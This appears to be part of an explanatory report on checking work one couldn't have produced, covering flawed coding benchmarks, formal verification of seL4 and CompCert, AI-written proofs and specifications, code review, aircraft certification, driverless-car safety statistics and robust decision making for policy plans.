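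The most common flaw was a test that depended on details missing from the description. In one task, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a correct repair that gives the function another name fails. In another, the tests cover three faults that the original programmer repaired at once, but the description mentions only one of them.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers counted 249. In 9.4% of all tasks, the engineers said the main problem was that the tests were too weak to catch an incomplete repair, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

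Many of these tests were too strict because programmers had written them to confirm one particular repair rather than any acceptable one. A council could make the same mistake by basing its criteria on the first scheme it receives. For instance, if it required a charge on both bridges, it would reject a scheme that cut traffic just as much through parking fees.

Tests can also pass faulty repairs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) adds formal specifications to the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which makes it possible to search for inputs on which a repair violates its specification. Of the repairs by Claude Opus 4.8 that had passed the ordinary tests, a quarter failed on at least one such input. This figure depends on the specifications being correct. An automated system wrote them, though each had to pass several checks.

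### Proving a kernel and a compiler correct

A proof can cover every input at once. One of the best-known examples concerns seL4, a small operating-system kernel, the program that controls a computer's hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with one another. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a machine-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code always follow an abstract specification. The kernel therefore never crashes or enters an infinite loop, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

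Rice's theorem didn't prevent this, because the team had designed the kernel to make the proof feasible. For example, they minimized interruptions while the kernel was running, so the proof had to cover fewer possible orders of events.

Designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, but proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those went into tools and libraries that other projects could use, and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of this kind to take about two person-years to build and six to prove. A customer who wanted this level of assurance but received such a kernel without a proof would therefore have to do more work than the people who wrote it. If the developers supplied the proof, the customer could have a computer check every step.

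The proof exposed 144 defects in the C code, many of them simple typing errors. Students' projects and an adaptation to another type of processor had already exposed 16 others before the main work on the proof began. However, a proof makes later changes take more work. One change affected less than 5% of the code, but updating the proof took about a person-year because the change broke assumptions that much of the proof relied on.

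The proof's conclusions also depend on things it doesn't cover. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, these include about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, and the hardware itself. The original proof also assumed the correctness of the compiler, which translates the kernel's code into instructions for the processor. On some processors, automatic tools now check this translation. A separate proof that secrets can't leak doesn't cover what an attacker might learn from how long an operation takes.

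Klein and colleagues acknowledge that the seL4 specification may not describe what users expect. People have to judge whether it does, though it is only a third as long as the C code when both are in the same notation. In his exchange with Christiano, Wentworth claimed that writing a specification is usually about as hard as writing the program. Writing seL4's specification took about four person-months, less than a fifth of the time spent designing and writing the kernel. But the team made about 300 changes to the specification during the proof, partly because they discovered mistakes.

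CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed in France. It comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves only as the original program allows. Leroy wrote in 2009 that the project had taken about three person-years and that proofs made up 76% of its 42,000 lines. The guarantee assumes that the project's formal descriptions of C and of the processor are accurate. It also doesn't cover mistakes in the original program, which CompCert will carry over into the machine code.

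In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues published tests of 11 compilers, including CompCert. They found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert, according to *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017). Yang's team found no wrong translations in CompCert's optimisation stage, which the proof covers, but did find them in the other compilers' optimisation stages.

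### Where verified systems fail

Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers so that the service can continue if one fails.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the proved part to disks and networks | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before writing a new one, so a crash in between lost data |
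| Specifications | 2 | One of Chapar's checks tested a condition that was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | An IronFleet tool could approve any program if the prover crashed |

The researchers spent more than eight months searching the three verified systems and found no bugs in how the systems implemented their protocols. Protocols are the rules by which the computers coordinate, and they are notoriously hard to implement. In four widely used unverified systems, users and developers reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The researchers warn against comparing bug totals, because the unverified systems are larger and have many more features. The verified systems were also research prototypes.

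One of the specification bugs shows how a proof can leave out something users take for granted. IronFleet's specification didn't rule out carrying out the same request twice. The program guarded against this, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. In the council's billing program, such a fault could charge a driver twice for one trip. IronFleet's developers confirmed the omission but disagreed that it was a bug, which no proof could settle. They had never meant to guarantee that each request would be carried out only once.

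A good way to test a specification is to make the program worse on purpose and see whether it still passes. A council could test its criteria the same way, using a deliberately bad scheme that meets the traffic target by closing the road to the hospital. If the scheme passes, the criteria need another condition.

### Can anyone prove that a running program is correct?

Computer scientists were already debating the value of program proofs in the 1970s. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read its proof, explain it to colleagues and use it in their own work, which exposes most errors over time. They doubted that program proofs could earn the same trust, because these are so long and tedious that nobody would want to read them.

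Supporters of verification could reply that a machine can check proofs that people would find too tedious to read. The seL4 proof runs to about 200,000 lines, and a small independent program can check it. This answers the objection about errors in the proof, but it doesn't catch errors in the specification. People still need to find those by reading, discussing and using the specification, much as De Millo and his co-authors described.

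The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in 1988. He argued that a proof can establish what a program does on an abstract machine, but a physical computer may overheat or have a faulty chip. Only observation can show how the computer will behave, and observation never gives the certainty of a proof. A group of computer scientists replied that he was attacking a parody of their field, because they didn't claim to prove anything about physical hardware. An engineer's calculations for a bridge are useful even though they also rely on a model.

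Both sides were partly right. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found came from false assumptions about things outside the proof, such as what a network does with a message. Verification seems to have worked very well in the proved parts. seL4's developers accept Fetzer's basic point and give the example of a cosmic ray that changes the computer's memory.

Fetzer's objection matters less when the assumptions have been tested well. Manufacturers have tested enormous numbers of processors, so relying on them is reasonable. The council has much less evidence about how its drivers will react to a charge.

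### When proofs become cheap

AI is making both programs and proofs cheaper to produce, but Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of Lean, thinks verification has fallen behind. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), he points out that Anthropic used AI agents to build a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody was formally verifying it.

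A smaller project suggests that AI could also write the proofs. Lean (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a compression library, into Lean without human help, got the converted code to pass the library's test suite and proved it correct. The blogger kirancodes calls this a landmark and credits it to ten AI agents, but also found bugs in the resulting tool, including one in the software that runs Lean programs.

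The main theorem is that compressing any data up to a chosen size limit and then decompressing it gives back the same data. The theorem would also hold for a pair of programs that just copied their input, which would save no space. It also doesn't cover what happens when someone opens a damaged file.

Proofs aren't yet easy to produce for every kind of program. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) tested whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 could write C functions that a verification tool could prove correct, and only 31.4% of 2,727 attempts succeeded. Newer models may do better.

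When proofs become easy to produce, the specification still needs checking. In the *SWE-Proof* experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 85% of the tasks without a formal specification and 95% with a correct one. When it had to write the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the others covered just part of the required behaviour.

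A model may also copy mistakes from the program into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and code that might be faulty. When the code was faulty, some specifications matched it instead of the requirement, or were too weak to expose the mismatch. Careful prompting didn't fully solve this. Similarly, a council that reads the consultant's scheme before deciding what counts as success may choose criteria that the scheme meets despite its faults.

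*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) measures three things: whether a verifier approves the program, whether the program is tied to a specification from outside, and whether that specification captures what people wanted. A planner who writes both a plan and its test can pass by choosing an easy test, even without intending to deceive. Having an expert review the test may not be enough, because experts can miss subtle errors in specifications too, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out.

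### Reviewing code that arrives faster

Few companies prove their programs correct. Most rely on colleagues to review proposed changes, called pull requests, before the changes become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how these reviews changed at a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

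The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Combined with the growth in volume, these shares imply that people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before, while the number reviewed only by software rose about ninefold.

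The company didn't see a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain. The data also come from a single company with unlimited access to AI tools.

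Evidence from open-source AI projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations, people typically reviewed a smaller share of the pull requests that showed signs of AI use than of other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

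The study by He and colleagues didn't record how many hours people spent writing and reviewing, so it can't establish which takes more work. But even if reviewing a change takes a tenth as long as writing it used to, a team can run out of reviewers once AI does the writing. A council with one transport officer would face the same problem if AI allowed consultants to send it a hundred schemes a month instead of one. It could have software screen them, but then it would need a way to check the software's judgement.

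### From programs to plans

Programmers can often tolerate imperfect checks because they have other ways to limit the damage. They can rerun a program with the same input until they find the cause of a fault. They can test a program in isolation, for example by running the council's billing program on invented vehicles with no connection to anyone's bank account. If a new version fails, they can roll back to the previous one.

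These protections have limits even for software. Restoring an old version of Verdi wouldn't recover the data it had lost, and nobody can take back a message that a program has sent. But they make software easier to check, and most plans don't have them. The council can't rerun the first year of its charge with the same weather and fuel prices to find out why traffic didn't fall. A pilot isolates the charge only partly, because drivers can move to other roads. Repeal doesn't undo everything the charge has caused.

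Formal proof can also cover only part of a plan. In the verified systems, most of the bugs were in a few hundred lines of code that connected the proved part to everything else. For a road charge, the part that someone could prove correct is small, and success depends mostly on things outside it. The council could prove that its billing program charges every vehicle the right amount and still have 90,000 cars a day in a centre where it wanted 80,000.

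## The record of engineering tests and certification

Engineers understand flight much better than anyone understands the habits of drivers. They can measure the strength of an alloy and calculate the lift on a wing, though they know less about the storms an aircraft will meet and how it will be repaired and flown. Regulators routinely approve aircraft that their own staff couldn't have designed, and faults in these designs rarely cause crashes. This record is some of the best evidence that people can check a design they couldn't have made.

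### From requirements to service

The Airbus A380, a double-deck airliner that began carrying passengers in 2007, went through the usual sequence of checks.

| Stage | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Goals that conflict or that nobody could test | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Calculation and simulation | Weak parts, across thousands of combinations of speed, weight and weather | Effects missing from the equations |
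| Component tests | Parts weaker than the calculations assume | Problems that arise only when parts work together |
| Full-scale tests | Errors in how the calculations combine the parts | Rare conditions and some effects of age |
| Certification | Requirements without enough evidence behind them | Mistakes that the manufacturer and regulator share |
| Monitoring in service | Faults that every earlier stage missed | Faults that destroy an aircraft without warning |

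Many of the requirements are numbers. A wing must survive 1.5 times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. Equipment failures that could destroy the aircraft should each occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators based this figure on past accidents. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million hours, and equipment caused about a tenth of these. If an aircraft has a hundred ways to fail this badly, the limit for each is

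10<sup>−6</sup> × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour

Airbus calculated that the A380's wings would be strong enough. In February 2006, engineers in Toulouse bent the wings of a complete airframe upwards until one broke at about 1.45 times the greatest expected load. This was about 3% short of the requirement, so Airbus strengthened the wing. The next month, 873 people left an A380 through half its exits in 78 seconds, within the limit of 90. The participants knew there was no fire, so this test was less realistic than the wing test. European and American regulators certified the design that December.

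Other faults appeared in service. An engine burst on a Qantas A380 in November 2010, though the crew landed safely. Investigators traced the failure to an oil pipe that the manufacturer had made too thin on one side, a defect that no check of the design would have found. While repairing the aircraft, engineers discovered cracks in brackets inside the wing, and in 2012 the European regulator ordered inspections of the whole fleet.

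Simpler production errors can get through too. In January 2024 a panel broke off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because someone had left out the bolts. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, John Downer, who studies technology and risk at the University of Bristol, finds the mistake worrying because it was so ordinary. He thinks a manufacturer's routine checks should catch it.

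Aircraft manufacturers run most of the tests themselves. Regulators review the plans and results and watch some of the tests, which takes far less work than designing an aircraft. But regulators rely on evidence that took a great deal of work to produce, as does a customer who receives the seL4 kernel with its proof.

### Checking the simulator

Before engineers rely on a simulator, they verify the program, for example by giving it a problem with a known exact solution. They then calibrate it, adjusting uncertain values until its results fit a set of measurements. They validate it by comparing its predictions with measurements they didn't use for calibration.

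TU Delft's *Verification, Calibration and Validation* introduces the three steps in its title using example models, including one of a tower. Suppose engineers use a real tower's sway in a light breeze to set the stiffness of their model. The model then predicts a sway of 60 mm in a 50 km/h wind, and instruments measure 63 mm. An error of about 5% may be acceptable for deciding whether people on the top floor will feel ill. But the match is much weaker evidence for a forecast at 150 km/h, when joints may slip, and the engineers can't create a wind that strong to test the forecast.

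Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify or validate a model of a natural system. By "verify" they meant showing that the model is true, not just that a program solves its equations. Natural systems are open, so influences from outside the model can always affect them. A successful prediction confirms a model only partially, because a wrong model can also make correct predictions.

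Groundwater offers a simple example. Let R be the rate at which rain soaks into a strip of land between two rivers, and T a measure of how easily water flows through the ground. In a simplified model, the height h of the water table at position x satisfies

d<sup>2</sup>h/dx<sup>2</sup> = −R/T

Measurements of the height therefore determine only the ratio R/T. A model in which R and T are both twice their true values will fit every measurement taken before any pumping. But if a town starts pumping, the water table falls by an amount proportional to 1/T, so this model predicts only half the true fall.

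Rykiel (1996) gives the modellers' reply in *Testing ecological models*, arguing that validating a model requires showing only that it performs well enough for a stated purpose, not that it is true. The groundwater model could be good enough for predicting the water table in an ordinary year, even though a short pumping test would show that it is wrong for planning a well. Oreskes didn't want scientists to give up modelling, and *Models in the Geosciences* (Bokulich and Oreskes, 2017) calls it indispensable.

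The reply describes engineering practice well, since Airbus only needed to know when the wing would break and could break one to find out. It is less reassuring when a plan will change a system in a new way. A traffic model may have passed every test on ordinary days, but it must now predict the effect of a charge that the city has never tried.

### Failures too rare to test

Even a realistic test may be too short to reveal a rare failure. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. To find a 95% upper limit on p, set this probability to 5% and take logarithms:

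n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

If a pump starts 300 times without failing, engineers can be 95% confident that its chance of failing is below about 1% per start. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

To show by testing that a flight computer fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that only just met this requirement would fail once in ten billion hours on average. Engineers would expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure with ten copies running at once, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

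Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli of NASA examined a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the reliability target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about another 340,000 years to appear.

Backup systems get around this only if engineers can show that the systems fail independently. If two computers each fail independently once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if 1% of the failures affect both, they will fail together about once in ten million hours. Butler and Finelli point out that separately written programs may share faults, and that no practical experiment can rule out such a small overlap.

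Engines can also fail together. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Java, though the crew restarted them and landed. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' reliance on backups leads to imperfect predictions of a system's reliability.

Some systems are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that receives one input a day would take only 1.3 years to test to their standard if each test took a tenth of a second. The testers would still need to know the correct output for each test. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one useful case, but probably not in all.

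### What 270 million driverless miles establish

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

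It takes much longer to show that the cars are slightly better. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) reports that RAND researchers estimated it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement. Over that distance, there would be about 54 deaths with human drivers and about 44 with cars that were 20% safer. The second number would typically vary by about √44, or 6.6, so a smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

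Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has now driven roughly the 275 million miles, but only about a twentieth of the 5 billion. In September 2026 it published results for more than 270 million miles driven without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas through the end of June. It estimates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

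The evidence on serious injuries is strong. Waymo's more detailed figures, which cover 220.6 million miles up to March 2026, imply that human drivers would have had about 50 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance. Waymo's cars had three. If their expected number were 7.8, there would be a 5% chance of three or fewer. We can therefore be 95% confident that the true reduction is at least 84%, if the estimate for human drivers is right.

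The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving Waymo cars in San Francisco and Arizona, and a third in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The first two occurred over 270 million miles, which is a rate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human rate at 1.1 to 1.4. But after two events the rule of three becomes a "rule of 6.3", which gives an upper limit of 2.3, so Waymo's rate could be higher than the human one. The comparison is rough, partly because the human rate covers the whole country and every type of road.

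An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, supports the broader result. It compared Waymo's cars with human drivers on crashes that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. Companies report even minor crashes, while human drivers report only about half of theirs, so the researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes to count.

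Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old ones. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest cars.

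These results apply to one company's cars, mostly on city streets in mild weather. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Waymo keeps changing its software, so the miles an older version drove are weaker evidence about a new one.

Most of this evidence arrived after Waymo had put the cars on public roads, so something else had to justify the launch. A safety researcher in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already have from their precautions. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death,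 the chance that it has the higher rate falls to about 1.4%. This requires far fewer than 275 million miles, but the result depends on whether the engineers had good reason to be 90% sure.

### An assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when an assumption of this kind is wrong. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which affected how it handled at steep angles. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down if a sensor showed too steep an angle. The program relied on one sensor at a time.

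Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within about four seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail movement in a simulator, but had not simulated the sensor fault that might cause it. That fault also set off other alarms. Faulty readings activated MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

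Checking the assumption would have cost very little compared with designing the aircraft. Boeing could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator, given them a false sensor reading with the alarms it triggers, and timed their responses. A congressional investigation later found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a similar failure in a simulator in 2012. But the people approving the aircraft accepted the assumption without testing ordinary crews this way, so it didn't help that the check was easier than the design. Similarly, a council should test how quickly drivers understand a new toll sign before it fines them for ignoring one.

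### A bridge outside the models of its time

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leading authority on suspension bridges, and his calculations showed that it could withstand the steady push of a much stronger wind. But the engineers' model left out the phenomenon that destroyed the bridge. When a deck twists, it changes the airflow around it, which can make the wind add energy to each twist.

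Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the design in 1938 for a federal lender, came close to catching the problem. The deck was 39 feet wide and the main span 2,800 feet long, a ratio of 1 to 72. He noticed that the deck was much narrower relative to its span than those of earlier suspension bridges and recommended widening it to 52 feet. But he couldn't point to an error in Moisseiff's calculations, and the narrow design went ahead.

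Condron could see that the bridge went beyond what engineers had experience with, but not how it would fail. A checker can often see that a design is new without having the designer's expertise. But knowing only this, the checker can't tell whether the novelty is dangerous or useful, and to act on Condron's warning, the people paying for the bridge would have had to spend more because of an unexplained doubt. After the collapse, engineers began routinely testing models of suspension bridges in wind tunnels.

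### Stable designs or good tests

Downer thinks aviation became safe mainly by learning from failures. To improve a system from one failure in 10,000 hours to one in 100,000, engineers must allow for conditions ten times rarer, which their tests and models are less likely to include. He estimates that the critical systems of modern jetliners go more than a billion hours between failures, far beyond what tests could establish. In his account, manufacturers achieved this by investigating accidents for decades and keeping new aircraft similar to old ones, even when a new material or layout looked better on paper.

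Defenders of testing and analysis can reply that engineers do much more than wait for accidents. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) says that in 40 years of safety engineering she has not seen the field work the way another critic, Erik Hollnagel, describes it. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that engineers can make analysis feasible by choosing suitable designs, such as those with few interacting parts. New aircraft are also often safe from the start. The Boeing 777 entered service in 1995 and had no passenger deaths in a crash until 2013. Experience with earlier jets might explain its first safe years, since experience with the 777 itself can't.

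The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, is a better test of the two views because it had no close predecessor. Before it entered service in 1952, no airline had flown passengers so high and so fast in a pressurised cabin. De Havilland tested a section of the cabin by repeatedly raising and lowering the pressure inside it, and it survived about 18,000 cycles. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after only about 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators put another Comet in a water tank and reproduced the failure after about 3,000 cycles. They concluded that de Havilland's engineers had unknowingly strengthened their test section by exposing it to a higher pressure before the cycles began.

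A better test could therefore have caught the fault, which supports Downer's critics. In Downer's favour, though, engineers learned what was wrong with the first test only because two aircraft had crashed. Testing and analysis probably catch most faults in a new aircraft, as they did with the A380's wing. Downer's explanation is more convincing for the rarest failures, since the rule of three implies that no affordable test programme could exclude them.

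For a plan with no predecessors, only testing and analysis are available at first, which may be enough if people can accept a moderate risk. Thirty independent trials without a failure would limit the chance of failure to about 10%, which may be low enough for a charge that the council can repeal. Yudkowsky's pivotal act would need a far lower limit, and there would be no trials or service record to justify it.

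A planner can narrow this gap by using familiar parts. If the council's scheme uses cameras and billing software that other cities have relied on for years, the checker can concentrate on the price, the boundary and the drivers. But familiar parts may still interact in a new way. Cameras that work well on a motorway may misread number plates in a queue of closely packed cars, and the charge could create such a queue at the boundary.

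## Policy analysis that tests plans against many possible futures

A council that can't predict how drivers will respond to a charge can still work out which responses would make the charge fail. It can then judge how likely those responses are, or change the scheme so that they matter less. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method of this kind called robust decision making. They designed it for plans whose effects last for decades, longer than anyone can forecast.

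Bankes (1993), in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis*, distinguished two uses of computer models. Analysts usually put what they know into a model and use it to predict. In exploratory modelling, each run is an experiment that shows what would happen if a particular set of assumptions were true. If nobody knows how many bus seats will be free next year, a traffic model can't predict the traffic, but it can show how traffic would differ between 5,000 free seats and 20,000. The assumptions don't have to be accurate, though analysts still have to validate how the model represents their effects.

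Lempert, Popper and Bankes turned this idea into a planning method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They call uncertainty "deep" when analysts don't know, or the people involved can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its possible states are, or how to value the results. A plan that is ideal for the best guess may then fail badly if the guess is wrong. They therefore look for a robust plan, one that does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

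Analysts and the people affected by the decision start by making four lists. For the charging scheme, they would list the uncertainties outside the council's control, such as fuel prices, and the plans the council could adopt. They would also list the measures of success, such as traffic and shop takings, and the models that predict those measures from the plans and uncertainties. Each combination of a model and a set of values for the uncertainties is one future. A computer runs every plan through hundreds to millions of futures, and the analysts look for the conditions that the failures share. They then revise the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again.

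Lempert and colleagues applied this approach to the world's economy and environment in the twenty-first century, with RAND experts representing different opinions about sustainable development. They found no fixed policy that was robust, so they turned to policies that change as results come in. In *Shaping the Future*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005) describe one that keeps emissions falling but has a "safety valve" to stop the cuts from becoming too expensive.

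### Finding what the failures have in common

Scenario discovery is the search for the conditions under which a plan fails. Analysts often use the patient rule induction method (PRIM), an algorithm that the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher described in 1999.

Suppose the council varies two figures, the number of free bus seats (from 0 to 30,000) and the share of employers who refund the charge (from 0 to 100%). It tests its scheme in 1,000 combinations spread evenly over both ranges, and the scheme misses its target in 320 of them. PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. It tries cutting a thin slice, such as 5% of the runs, from either end of each range, and makes the cut that leaves the highest failure rate among the remaining runs. Here it might remove the 50 runs with the most free seats, only one of which failed. That raises the failure rate from 32% to 33.6%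 (319 of 950 runs). PRIM then repeats the process on the smaller box. It is called "patient" because it cuts thin slices, so one poor cut has little effect.

In a smaller box, a higher share of the runs are usually failures, but more failures are left outside. Suppose that after many cuts, the box contains the 300 runs with fewer than 15,000 free seats and more than 40% of employers paying refunds, and that 270 of them failed. The box's density, the share of its runs that failed, is 90%. Its coverage, the share of all failures that it contains, is 270 out of 320, or 84%. Analysts choose the box that they think best balances density and coverage, and they prefer one with few conditions because people can understand it. They can then run PRIM again on the runs outside the box to look for another cause of failure.

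The checker now has two things to investigate, the buses and the refunds. The scheme failed in 32% of the runs, but that doesn't mean it has a 32% chance of failing, because the council spread the combinations evenly without knowing how likely each one was.

### Three plans and one question

Suppose the council is considering three plans. Plan A is the full charge, plan B combines a lower charge with extra buses, and plan C closes a few streets. The table shows each plan's score in four futures, where a higher score means a better result.

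| Future | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses have room, few refunds | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Buses have room, many refunds | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| Buses full, few refunds | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Buses full, many refunds | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Average with equal weights | 60 | 58.75 | 40 |
| Largest regret | 40 | 30 | 60 |

A plan's regret in a future is the best score any listed plan achieves there minus the plan's own score. In the last future, plan A scores 0 and plan C scores 40, so plan A's regret is 40. Plan B's largest regret is 30, in the future where the buses have room and plan A scores 100. Plan A is slightly better on average, but a council that wants to keep its largest regret small would choose plan B.

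The average gives each future the same weight, for which the council may have no good reason. Let p be the probability that the buses have room, and suppose that if they are full, many refunds are as likely as few. Plan A's expected score is 100p + 20(1 − p), and plan B's is 70p + 47.5(1 − p). Plan A is better when

57.5p > 27.5

which means when p is above about 48%. The checker therefore has one question to answer instead of a full forecast: is the chance that the buses will have room higher than 48%?

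The answer needn't be precise. The threshold would be 40% if refunds never occurred when the buses were full, and 54% if refunds always occurred then. A checker who is confident that the probability is above 54% can recommend plan A over plan B without knowing how often refunds occur.

This is a good example of checking that takes much less knowledge than a forecast, but it relies on the table's scores, which come from a traffic model and can't be verified by counting bus seats. If plan A really scores 85 instead of 100 when the buses have room, the threshold rises from 48% to 65%.

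### Testing plans for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies nearly 40 million people in the United States. A 1922 agreement divides its water between four upstream states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) and three downstream ones (Arizona, California and Nevada). In 2010 these states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that manages the river's main dams, began studying whether the river could meet the states' water needs until 2060. RAND's analysts helped them use robust decision making.

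The study combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six forecasts of demand and two sets of rules for operating the reservoirs to make 23,508 futures. The Bureau's existing model simulated the river and 12 reservoirs month by month in each future. The study focused mainly on two goals. The upstream states had to let at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow downstream, averaged over any ten years, and Lake Mead, the main downstream reservoir, had to stay above 1,000 feet. An acre-foot supplies about three households for a year.

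Under existing management, both goals failed in many futures. For Lake Mead, the analysts traced the danger to a long-term average flow below 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaging below 13 million. Both conditions had occurred in the historical record. The upstream goal was vulnerable to conditions that appeared only in climate change projections.

The study then tested four portfolios of remedies, such as saving water on farms, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater. One included every option under consideration, one emphasised reliable supply, one emphasised the environment, and the last included only the options shared by the second and third. In futures with declining flows, the full portfolio and the reliability portfolio protected Lake Mead best but cost $5.5–7.5 billion a year, compared with about $5 billion for the environmental portfolio. Groves,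 Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that conservation in cities and on farms and the desalination of groundwater were consistently effective. The states went on to develop some of the options they were least likely to regret.

Evan Bloom, a RAND analyst, later found that even the full list of remedies might not be enough. If the chance of a severe decline in flow was about 30% or more, the states would probably need more drastic measures, such as water markets or new technology.

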